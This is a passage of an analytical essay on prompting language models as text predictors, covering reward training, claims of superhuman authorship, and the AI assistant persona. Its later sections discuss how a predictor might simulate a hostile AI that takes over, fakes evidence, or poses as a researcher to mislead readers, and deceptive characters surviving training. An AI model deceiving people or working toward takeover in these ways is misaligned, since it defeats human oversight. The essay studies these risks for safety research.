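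Cai and colleagues got around this by briefly training the model on a teacher's worked solutions to a few problems at or just beyond the limit of its ability, then returning to reward training, and repeating this three times. On average over five models, this raised the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points over the starting model, while ordinary reward training lowered it by about half a point. Reward training alone therefore mostly made the models more reliable on problems they could already sometimes solve. The improvement depended on a teacher's solutions, which nobody has for the physics of 2150.

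### Whether the author still matters

The argument does not seem to apply to a model trained with rewards for checked answers. Whether a proof passes the check does not depend on who wrote it, and training raises the probability of whatever passes. The argument assumes that the model writes what would follow in its training distribution, and this training deliberately makes that assumption false. A user can then ask for a proof without mentioning a genius.

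An equally fair reply is that such a model is outside the argument's scope, because the argument was about how a text predictor treats a claim in its prompt. AI systems proved famous open problems in 2026, but that does not show that a text predictor would treat a title page dated 2150 as genuine. A model trained with rewards could produce correct proofs on request and still continue the title page as science fiction.

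The result about KL penalties makes the two replies more similar than they look. An ideally trained model is still the base model, conditioned on its answer passing the check. An imitator cannot fake this evidence, because the check examines the answer itself. But if every answer to a prompt gets the same reward, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is constant and cancels out. The ideal model then answers that prompt exactly as the base model would, and is just as likely to write what a novelist or forger would write. The argument would therefore still apply fully wherever there is no check.

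Real training changes weights that all prompts share, so its effects spread beyond the prompts used in training. Some recent experiments suggest that much of what spreads is a way of working. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared a 4-billion-parameter base model, which solved 10.0 percent of a set of competition problems, with a reward-trained version that solved 19.3 percent. The researchers had the base model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's first-choice token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed only about 4 percent of tokens and recovered 90.5 percent of the gain.

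Every mixed answer began with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening. Forcing the base model to start with that word, with no other help, recovered 35 percent of the gain. Although the word doesn't describe the author's ability, it may work because it usually opens a text in which someone patiently works through a problem. That would make it a better prompt than an introduction to a superintelligence. Favouring the base model's most probable answers more strongly gave no consistent gain on these problems.

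In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion by editing activations. They used a reasoning model to decide when its base model should take a step such as checking a result or setting a subgoal, then added a vector to the base model's activations to prompt that step. This closed about 76 percent of the performance gap between the two for reasoning models trained with rewards. It closed only 11 percent for those trained on a teacher's solutions, which suggests that these models had learned new methods from the teacher.

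These results fit the view that reward training selects among things a base model can already do. But trained models also depart from ideal conditioning. Hubinger and colleagues note that these models often settle on one good answer and stop producing others that are equally good. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, 16 answers from the base model had an average of 15.6 different openings, compared with 3.2 for the trained model.

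It is therefore hard to predict how a model rewarded only for mathematics would continue the 2150 textbook. It might apply the reasoning it learned from mathematics and attempt the physics. Or it might use that reasoning to conclude that nobody could have written the page in 2150, and continue with better-reasoned science fiction.

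## When superhuman authors exist

The argument depends on claims of superhuman authorship being almost never true in the texts a predictor learned from. Whether that holds depends on how old those texts are, and the premise is becoming outdated. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the change with an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990, such a game most likely came from exceptional human players, but in 2022 a strong enough game almost certainly came from a machine.

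This inference works even if nobody names the author, because the moves are the evidence and a weak player can't fake them. Only the prior odds have changed. Suppose, with invented figures, that in 1990 people played a thousand games of that standard for every one played by a machine, and that by 2022 the ratio had reversed. For the same moves, the odds in favour of a machine would have risen by a factor of a million, or about 20 bits.

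### Mathematics in 2026

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows hardly faster than $n$, so that for any fixed $\varepsilon>0$ it eventually stays below $n^{1+\varepsilon}$. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved this. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), the model proved that for some fixed $\varepsilon>0$, there are arbitrarily large sets of $n$ points with at least $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ unit distances. The Decoder reports that the mathematician Will Sawin puts the gain at roughly one percent more pairs for every doubling of the number of points, which makes $\varepsilon$ about 0.014. The paper names OpenAI as its only author, although one person used the model and two others checked the proof.

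That summer, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten more results. Each settles a long-standing open problem or makes substantial progress on one, in fields including coding theory, group theory and lattice cryptography. On 2 August, Yuen (2026) wrote in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the ten included work on a subject he had spent a couple of years on in graduate school.

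A model's training text from 2026 will therefore include correct proofs rightly credited to an AI, along with false claims. AIChief, retelling a TechCrunch story, recalls that seven months before the May announcement an OpenAI vice president said GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. GPT-5 had in fact found correct solutions that people had already published, so the claim credited it with their work. OpenAI (2026) judged in February that at least five of its model's attempts at a set of research problems called First Proof were probably correct, which left several doubtful or wrong.

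For a mixed record like this, Laplace's rule gives the next claim a probability of $(k+1)/(n+2)$ after $k$ true claims out of $n$. With invented tallies:

| Kind of claim | True so far | False so far | Probability for the next one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any text in which an AI does what no human could | 20 | 10,000 | 0.2% |
| An AI company says its model settled a named open problem | 20 | 5 | 78% |
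| Someone announces a theory uniting gravity and quantum theory | 0 | 10,000 | 0.01% |

Twenty true claims make little difference among ten thousand stories, but they matter much more if the predictor can tell a company announcement from a story. For announcements that a named model has settled a named conjecture, the premise that such claims are almost never true is already false. It might become closer to true again, because hoaxers can now copy the style of the real announcements, and if many did, the share of true ones would fall.

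The change also weakens the assumption that a human wrote any text that falsely claims a superhuman author. Someone who forges the 2150 physics textbook today can have a chatbot write the chapter on gravity. A predictor trained on recent text should allow for this, so the forged chapter it generates may contain better mathematics than the forger could have written alone.

A model whose training data end in 2025 has no record of the 2026 results and might well treat a true announcement of them as fiction. Recent systems get much of their ability from reward training, so the results matter here mainly as text that later predictors will learn from.

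### Claims far above the record

Nobody had disproved Erdős's conjecture in almost eighty years, but that doesn't show that nobody could have. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* notes that the tools were not new, although their use on this problem seems to be. It quotes Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, as saying the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, thought AIs had an advantage because they can try all known methods and keep going for longer when the work is difficult.

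So the record of 2026 supports the claim that an author is a tireless expert who knows every existing method, but gives much less support to the claim that an author has unified physics. The physics claim still belongs in the last row of the table, which has no true cases.

Suppose a predictor fully accepts that an AI from 2026 wrote the chapter on gravity and quantum theory. Its best prediction is then a clear survey of existing approaches, with the problem described as unsolved, because that is what such an AI would write. The user gets roughly the same sound textbook as if the predictor had assumed a cataloguer's typing error, but with newer references.

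AIs prove harder theorems every few months, and a predictor might also extend that trend to an author dated 2028. It would then have to produce the harder proofs itself, and the later the date the user gives, the less the trend constrains what such an author would write.

People seem to get new proofs from current systems by organising the work. After another success in 2026, OpenAI released the prompt. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that most of it was there to make the model put in the necessary effort. The prompt directed the model to divide the task among up to 64 parallel agents.

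### How the AI assistant became a real author

The AI assistant is a non-human author that began as fiction and later became real. One early user recalls that from December 2019, players of AI Dungeon, a text game built on GPT-2, could write their own scenarios. One of the most popular was a conversation between a human and an advanced AI that was friendly and very helpful, though no such AI existed at the time.

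Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) used the same method at the AI company Anthropic in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. Two of them quickly wrote 14 conversations between a person and a helpful AI, about 4,600 words in all, and did not tune them. The researchers put these conversations before each user's question. None showed the AI refusing a dangerous request, yet models given this prompt often avoided harmful behaviour. The researchers also trained a model to make the same predictions without the prompt, so that it played the assistant by default.

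A predictor reading those 14 conversations in 2021 should have inferred, correctly, that a person had made them up. Prompting a model with them was still useful for ordinary questions, which people could already answer. But Askell and colleagues suspected that a prompt might only get a model to imitate some blend of its training data, so that it would never do better than those data. They also wanted the model to be honest about its own abilities, and feared that it would only seem honest, for example by implying that it could book a flight. That could be true of a fictional assistant, whose writer decides what it can do.

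nostalgebraist (2025), in *the void*, an essay on how this character developed, argues that its creators left most of it blank. In the discussion of *the void*, nostalgebraist suggests that most of the noticeable qualities of today's assistants have one of two origins. Either people chose them early on, perhaps without much thought, or models filled in details that nobody had specified. Some of the material for filling them in came from what people were writing about language models.

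Models soon had real examples as well. Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the heading "The future of AI", and it wrote a bland article that ended by crediting "an AI writer". When they put the credit line at the start, the model named the author as Sophia. The model may have credited an AI in the first case because it recognised its own prose as typical of one, or because it had learned that credits at the end of an article often belong to AIs. Post-training could also have inclined it to call itself an AI. These were single samples, but they show that by then a language model could treat an AI as a plausible author of an ordinary web page.

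Marks and colleagues regard the assistant as a character that the model simulates, and they find traces of several sources in current models. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors", as a human author would. When the researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model gave the goal as making paperclips. This is a stock goal from stories, and the researchers think it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged it. They also expect that if developers didn't shape an assistant's expressions of emotion, the assistant would copy those of earlier assistants in its training data.

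Pages labeled as the work of an AI assistant are now often genuine. What the predictor writes under that label depends on the mixture of humans, fictional robots and earlier chatbots from which it learned the assistant role.

A commenter on *the void* thought that earlier models' output influences later models more than any particular discussion of AI does. The commenter imagined models trained on a lot of text about Sydney, the erratic persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, that tended to play Sydney when acting as a chatbot. Penalising every mention of Sydney might then train them to hide the resemblance without removing it.

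Hubinger doubted that public discussion of misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) matters much. In a toy model with one good and one bad character, he guessed that more of this discussion might shift the odds by a couple of bits, while post-training applies far more pressure. Someone replied that many different characters, including deceptive ones, would behave well throughout training. This seems right as a matter of probability, because if a good character and a deceptive one give the same answers in training, those answers can't distinguish them, and the couple of bits from earlier text still affect the odds.

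Some experimental evidence suggests that earlier text matters. Marks and colleagues cite 2026 work by Tice and others, who found that the assistant behaved worse after post-training when the prediction stage included a larger share of text about badly behaved AIs, and better when it included more about well-behaved ones. Anthropic is less sure that the assistant can still be understood as a simulated character as post-training becomes longer and more intensive.

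### A post from 2050

A predictor that accepts an attribution has to predict what that author would write, even if the author is hostile. Wentworth, who wanted to change a model's internals to reach a safer world, illustrated the danger with his own forum posts. In his example, a user asks a model for a post that Wentworth will write in 2050. If the model generalises too little from its data, the post repeats what he has already said. If it generalises very well, it may correctly work out that an AI takes over the world before 2050. It then predicts a post by a superhuman AI that poses as him and tries to influence the reader in ways that help it take over.

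The request is useful only if the model generalises enough to produce new research but not enough to forecast the takeover. Wentworth said that nobody knows how wide this range is, or whether it is wide enough to be useful. In 2022, he thought that asking for a post from 2025 was much safer than asking for one from 2050. He would have started with dates in the near future and checked each result for warnings before asking for later ones.

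The probability a predictor assigns to a world without a takeover can fall quickly as the date gets later. For example, if it gives each year after 2026 a 10 percent chance of a takeover when none has happened yet, the probability of no takeover is 66 percent by the end of 2030 and 8 percent by the end of 2050.

However, the predictor has to predict a post, and not every world contains a suitable one. An AI that has taken over may have no reason to write on a forum under Wentworth's name. Suppose a suitable post exists in half of the worlds without a takeover and in 1% of the worlds with one. The odds that a 2050 post is really Wentworth's are then $0.08\times0.5$ to $0.92\times0.01$, or a little over 4 to 1. The danger therefore depends on how many future AIs would want earlier predictors to pick up their writing. Hubinger and colleagues concede that many wouldn't care, but some might, and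 publishing one misleading piece of research would take them little effort.

Wentworth also saw a limit on how much this could help. If the model assigns humanity a 1 in 32 chance of surviving advanced AI, people need 5 bits of help, and the more help they need, the less likely predicted research is to supply it. Hubinger and colleagues describe a similar problem. Predicting the future is fairly safe if hostile AIs are unlikely to exist then, but in that case the world was probably going to be fine anyway.

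One reader suggested a way to get a lot of research without predicting text from a distant date. The model would predict one researcher's work over a short period, then predict the same period again with the researcher's notes already on the desk, and repeat this many times. Little time passes outside the loop, so an AI has little opportunity to take over. Hubinger and colleagues object that any scheme that feeds results back in this way becomes less plausible with each round, because a year's worth of notes is much less likely to appear overnight than over a year. Eventually the model would correctly infer that a predictor like itself had written the notes. They still see a problem with this, because the model might predict that the other predictor is misaligned.

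### Why improbable requests point to a hostile AI

Moving the date back to the present does not remove the danger. The secret AI that could fake evidence in a prompt could also arrange for a requested text to appear, if it knew what users would ask for. If the model gives such an AI a probability $a$, and people would produce the text without one with probability $e$, the odds that the AI is behind it are about $a$ to $e$. With $a$ at an invented 1 in 10,000:

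| Requested text | Probability that people produce it | Probability that the AI is behind it |
|---|---|---|
| A useful research paper within a year | 1 in 10 | 0.1% |
| A major advance within a year | 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| A full solution to alignment within a year | 1 in 100,000 | 91% |
| A full solution tomorrow | 1 in 10 million | 99.9% |

Hubinger and colleagues stress that the training data need not contain any text by such an AI. The predictor only has to represent the possibility that one could exist and might try to deceive people, which many human readers already recognize. An impressive text that people were unlikely to write then raises the probability that such an AI wrote it, so models may start predicting what hostile superhuman AIs would write before any exist.

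The earlier conclusion that a claim of superhuman authorship leads to science fiction still holds for prompts that a human could have written. A novelist can write a title page dated 2150, so fiction explains it far better than a secret AI does. The secret AI becomes a serious candidate only when the prompt contains something that novelists and forgers could not produce. A user who rules out human imitators may therefore be left with an AI imitator, which is much harder to rule out.

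The quality of the imitation also matters. A weak model can only guess what a hostile superintelligence would write. Hubinger and colleagues think even that is dangerous, and compare it to following the advice of a human doing their best to act like a hostile superintelligence. Claude's mention of paperclips suggests that at least some of these guesses still come from stories, and a reader can easily spot a villain who talks about them. Real records of AI misconduct would give later models more convincing material to imitate.

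Drawing many samples, which earlier looked like a way to find a rare genuine author, also increases the risk of getting one from a hostile AI. If each sample independently has a probability $p$ of coming from a hostile AI, a user should expect to get such a sample after about $1/p$ draws. That is roughly a thousand draws for the paper in the first row and eleven for the major advance. The samples might not be independent, though. If the model puts all its probability on one answer to whether hostile AIs exist, and only the user is uncertain, then either all the samples are safe or none are, and drawing more adds no risk.

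### Asking for human work under better conditions

Hubinger and colleagues would rather ask for the most useful work that humans could produce in a world that gives them more time or fewer rivals. The prompt might describe a natural disaster that has destroyed the factories that make advanced chips, a breakdown in supply chains, or a loss of investor interest in AI. They even consider a nuclear war that some alignment researchers survive, since it could give those researchers decades without powerful computers. The event must slow AI down a lot, and the model must not assign it too low a probability, but it doesn't have to be desirable.

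The alternative has an advantage over an announced genius because its author is a competent researcher, and the training data contain thousands of those. It also doesn't require the model to have an accurate idea of a superintelligence. In principle, the work could go well beyond anything a researcher has written so far, if the model can predict how ordinary people build on one another's results over many years.

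But the model has only reports of the disaster, and a hostile AI that already exists could have faked them. No story about the future can lower the probability of an AI author below the probability that such an AI is active now. Each added condition also makes the whole story less likely, so an elaborate prompt can increase the danger it was meant to reduce. The user may not notice, because the model may have much more information than the user about how likely a war is.

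Readers made this objection to Jermyn's textbook from the year 4000, the product of a two-thousand-year ban on AI research. One reader allowed that such a world might have a powerful religion that distrusts computers but still studies alignment, but feared instead that an AI had taken over a few years earlier and was putting the world through "weird dances" so that people would simulate it. The reader argued that the present world seems safe but very rarely leads to such a strange future, so more of that future's probability may come from pasts that were not safe. Someone else asked why a scheming AI should be more likely than humans who simply did something odd. That is a fair question, because the answer depends on probabilities that nobody has estimated.

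A prompt can describe something improbable without giving evidence of an AI. For example, a prompt could specify whether it rains on each of thirty days. If rain and sun are equally likely, any particular sequence has a probability of about one in a billion. But the sequence is exactly as improbable in a world with an AI that leaves the weather alone as in a world without one, so it is no evidence of an AI. A commenter on Wentworth's post hoped to exploit this with a prompt describing ordinary weather that happened to affect turnout in key districts, so that voters elected politicians who restrict AI. Each day would look normal, and the model would infer a safer world.

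The commenter also saw the flaw. The user chose this weather for its political effect, and a model that detects the effect may assign some probability to someone having arranged it. The plan works only if the conditions reduce the probability of a hostile AI faster than they make the whole story look arranged.

A model might also explain a surprisingly good piece of research by assuming that the field is more advanced than it is in our world. Hubinger and colleagues mention this possibility, which would limit how suspicious a request could look. The user would then get human work from a slightly different present. Nobody knows whether real models would make this assumption.

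Hubinger and colleagues also consider a model trained only on data from before powerful AIs were plausible, and asked only about the period up to the present. Such a model starts with a much lower probability that a secret AI exists. It also lacks everything people have learned since its data ended, and that gap grows each year. A model trained on recent data and asked about a changed past avoids the gap, but its training data contradicts the changed events. If the prompt describes a nuclear war in 2020, the model may predict text as if the prompt were fiction or someone had tampered with the evidence.

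Another option is to accept that the author may be an AI and try to make it a trustworthy one. The prompt could report that every major laboratory has adopted a particular method of building AI safely. News of the method's success can raise the probability the model assigns to it working, but if the model gives it almost no chance to begin with, the same news suggests a mistake or a deception. The user therefore already needs a good idea of how to align a superhuman AI before asking the model for help with it.

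Whatever conditions a user chooses, Hubinger and colleagues advise against asking for more than the model can produce, since this makes it more likely to infer an AI author without improving the text. They suggest working through a list of requests from modest to ambitious and stopping when the output stops improving. They hope that, under favourable conditions, the safe range might stretch from what a typical researcher could do to what the best conceivable group of humans could do. Beyond that, they expect a predictor to infer an AI author almost every time, because no human society could have produced the text.
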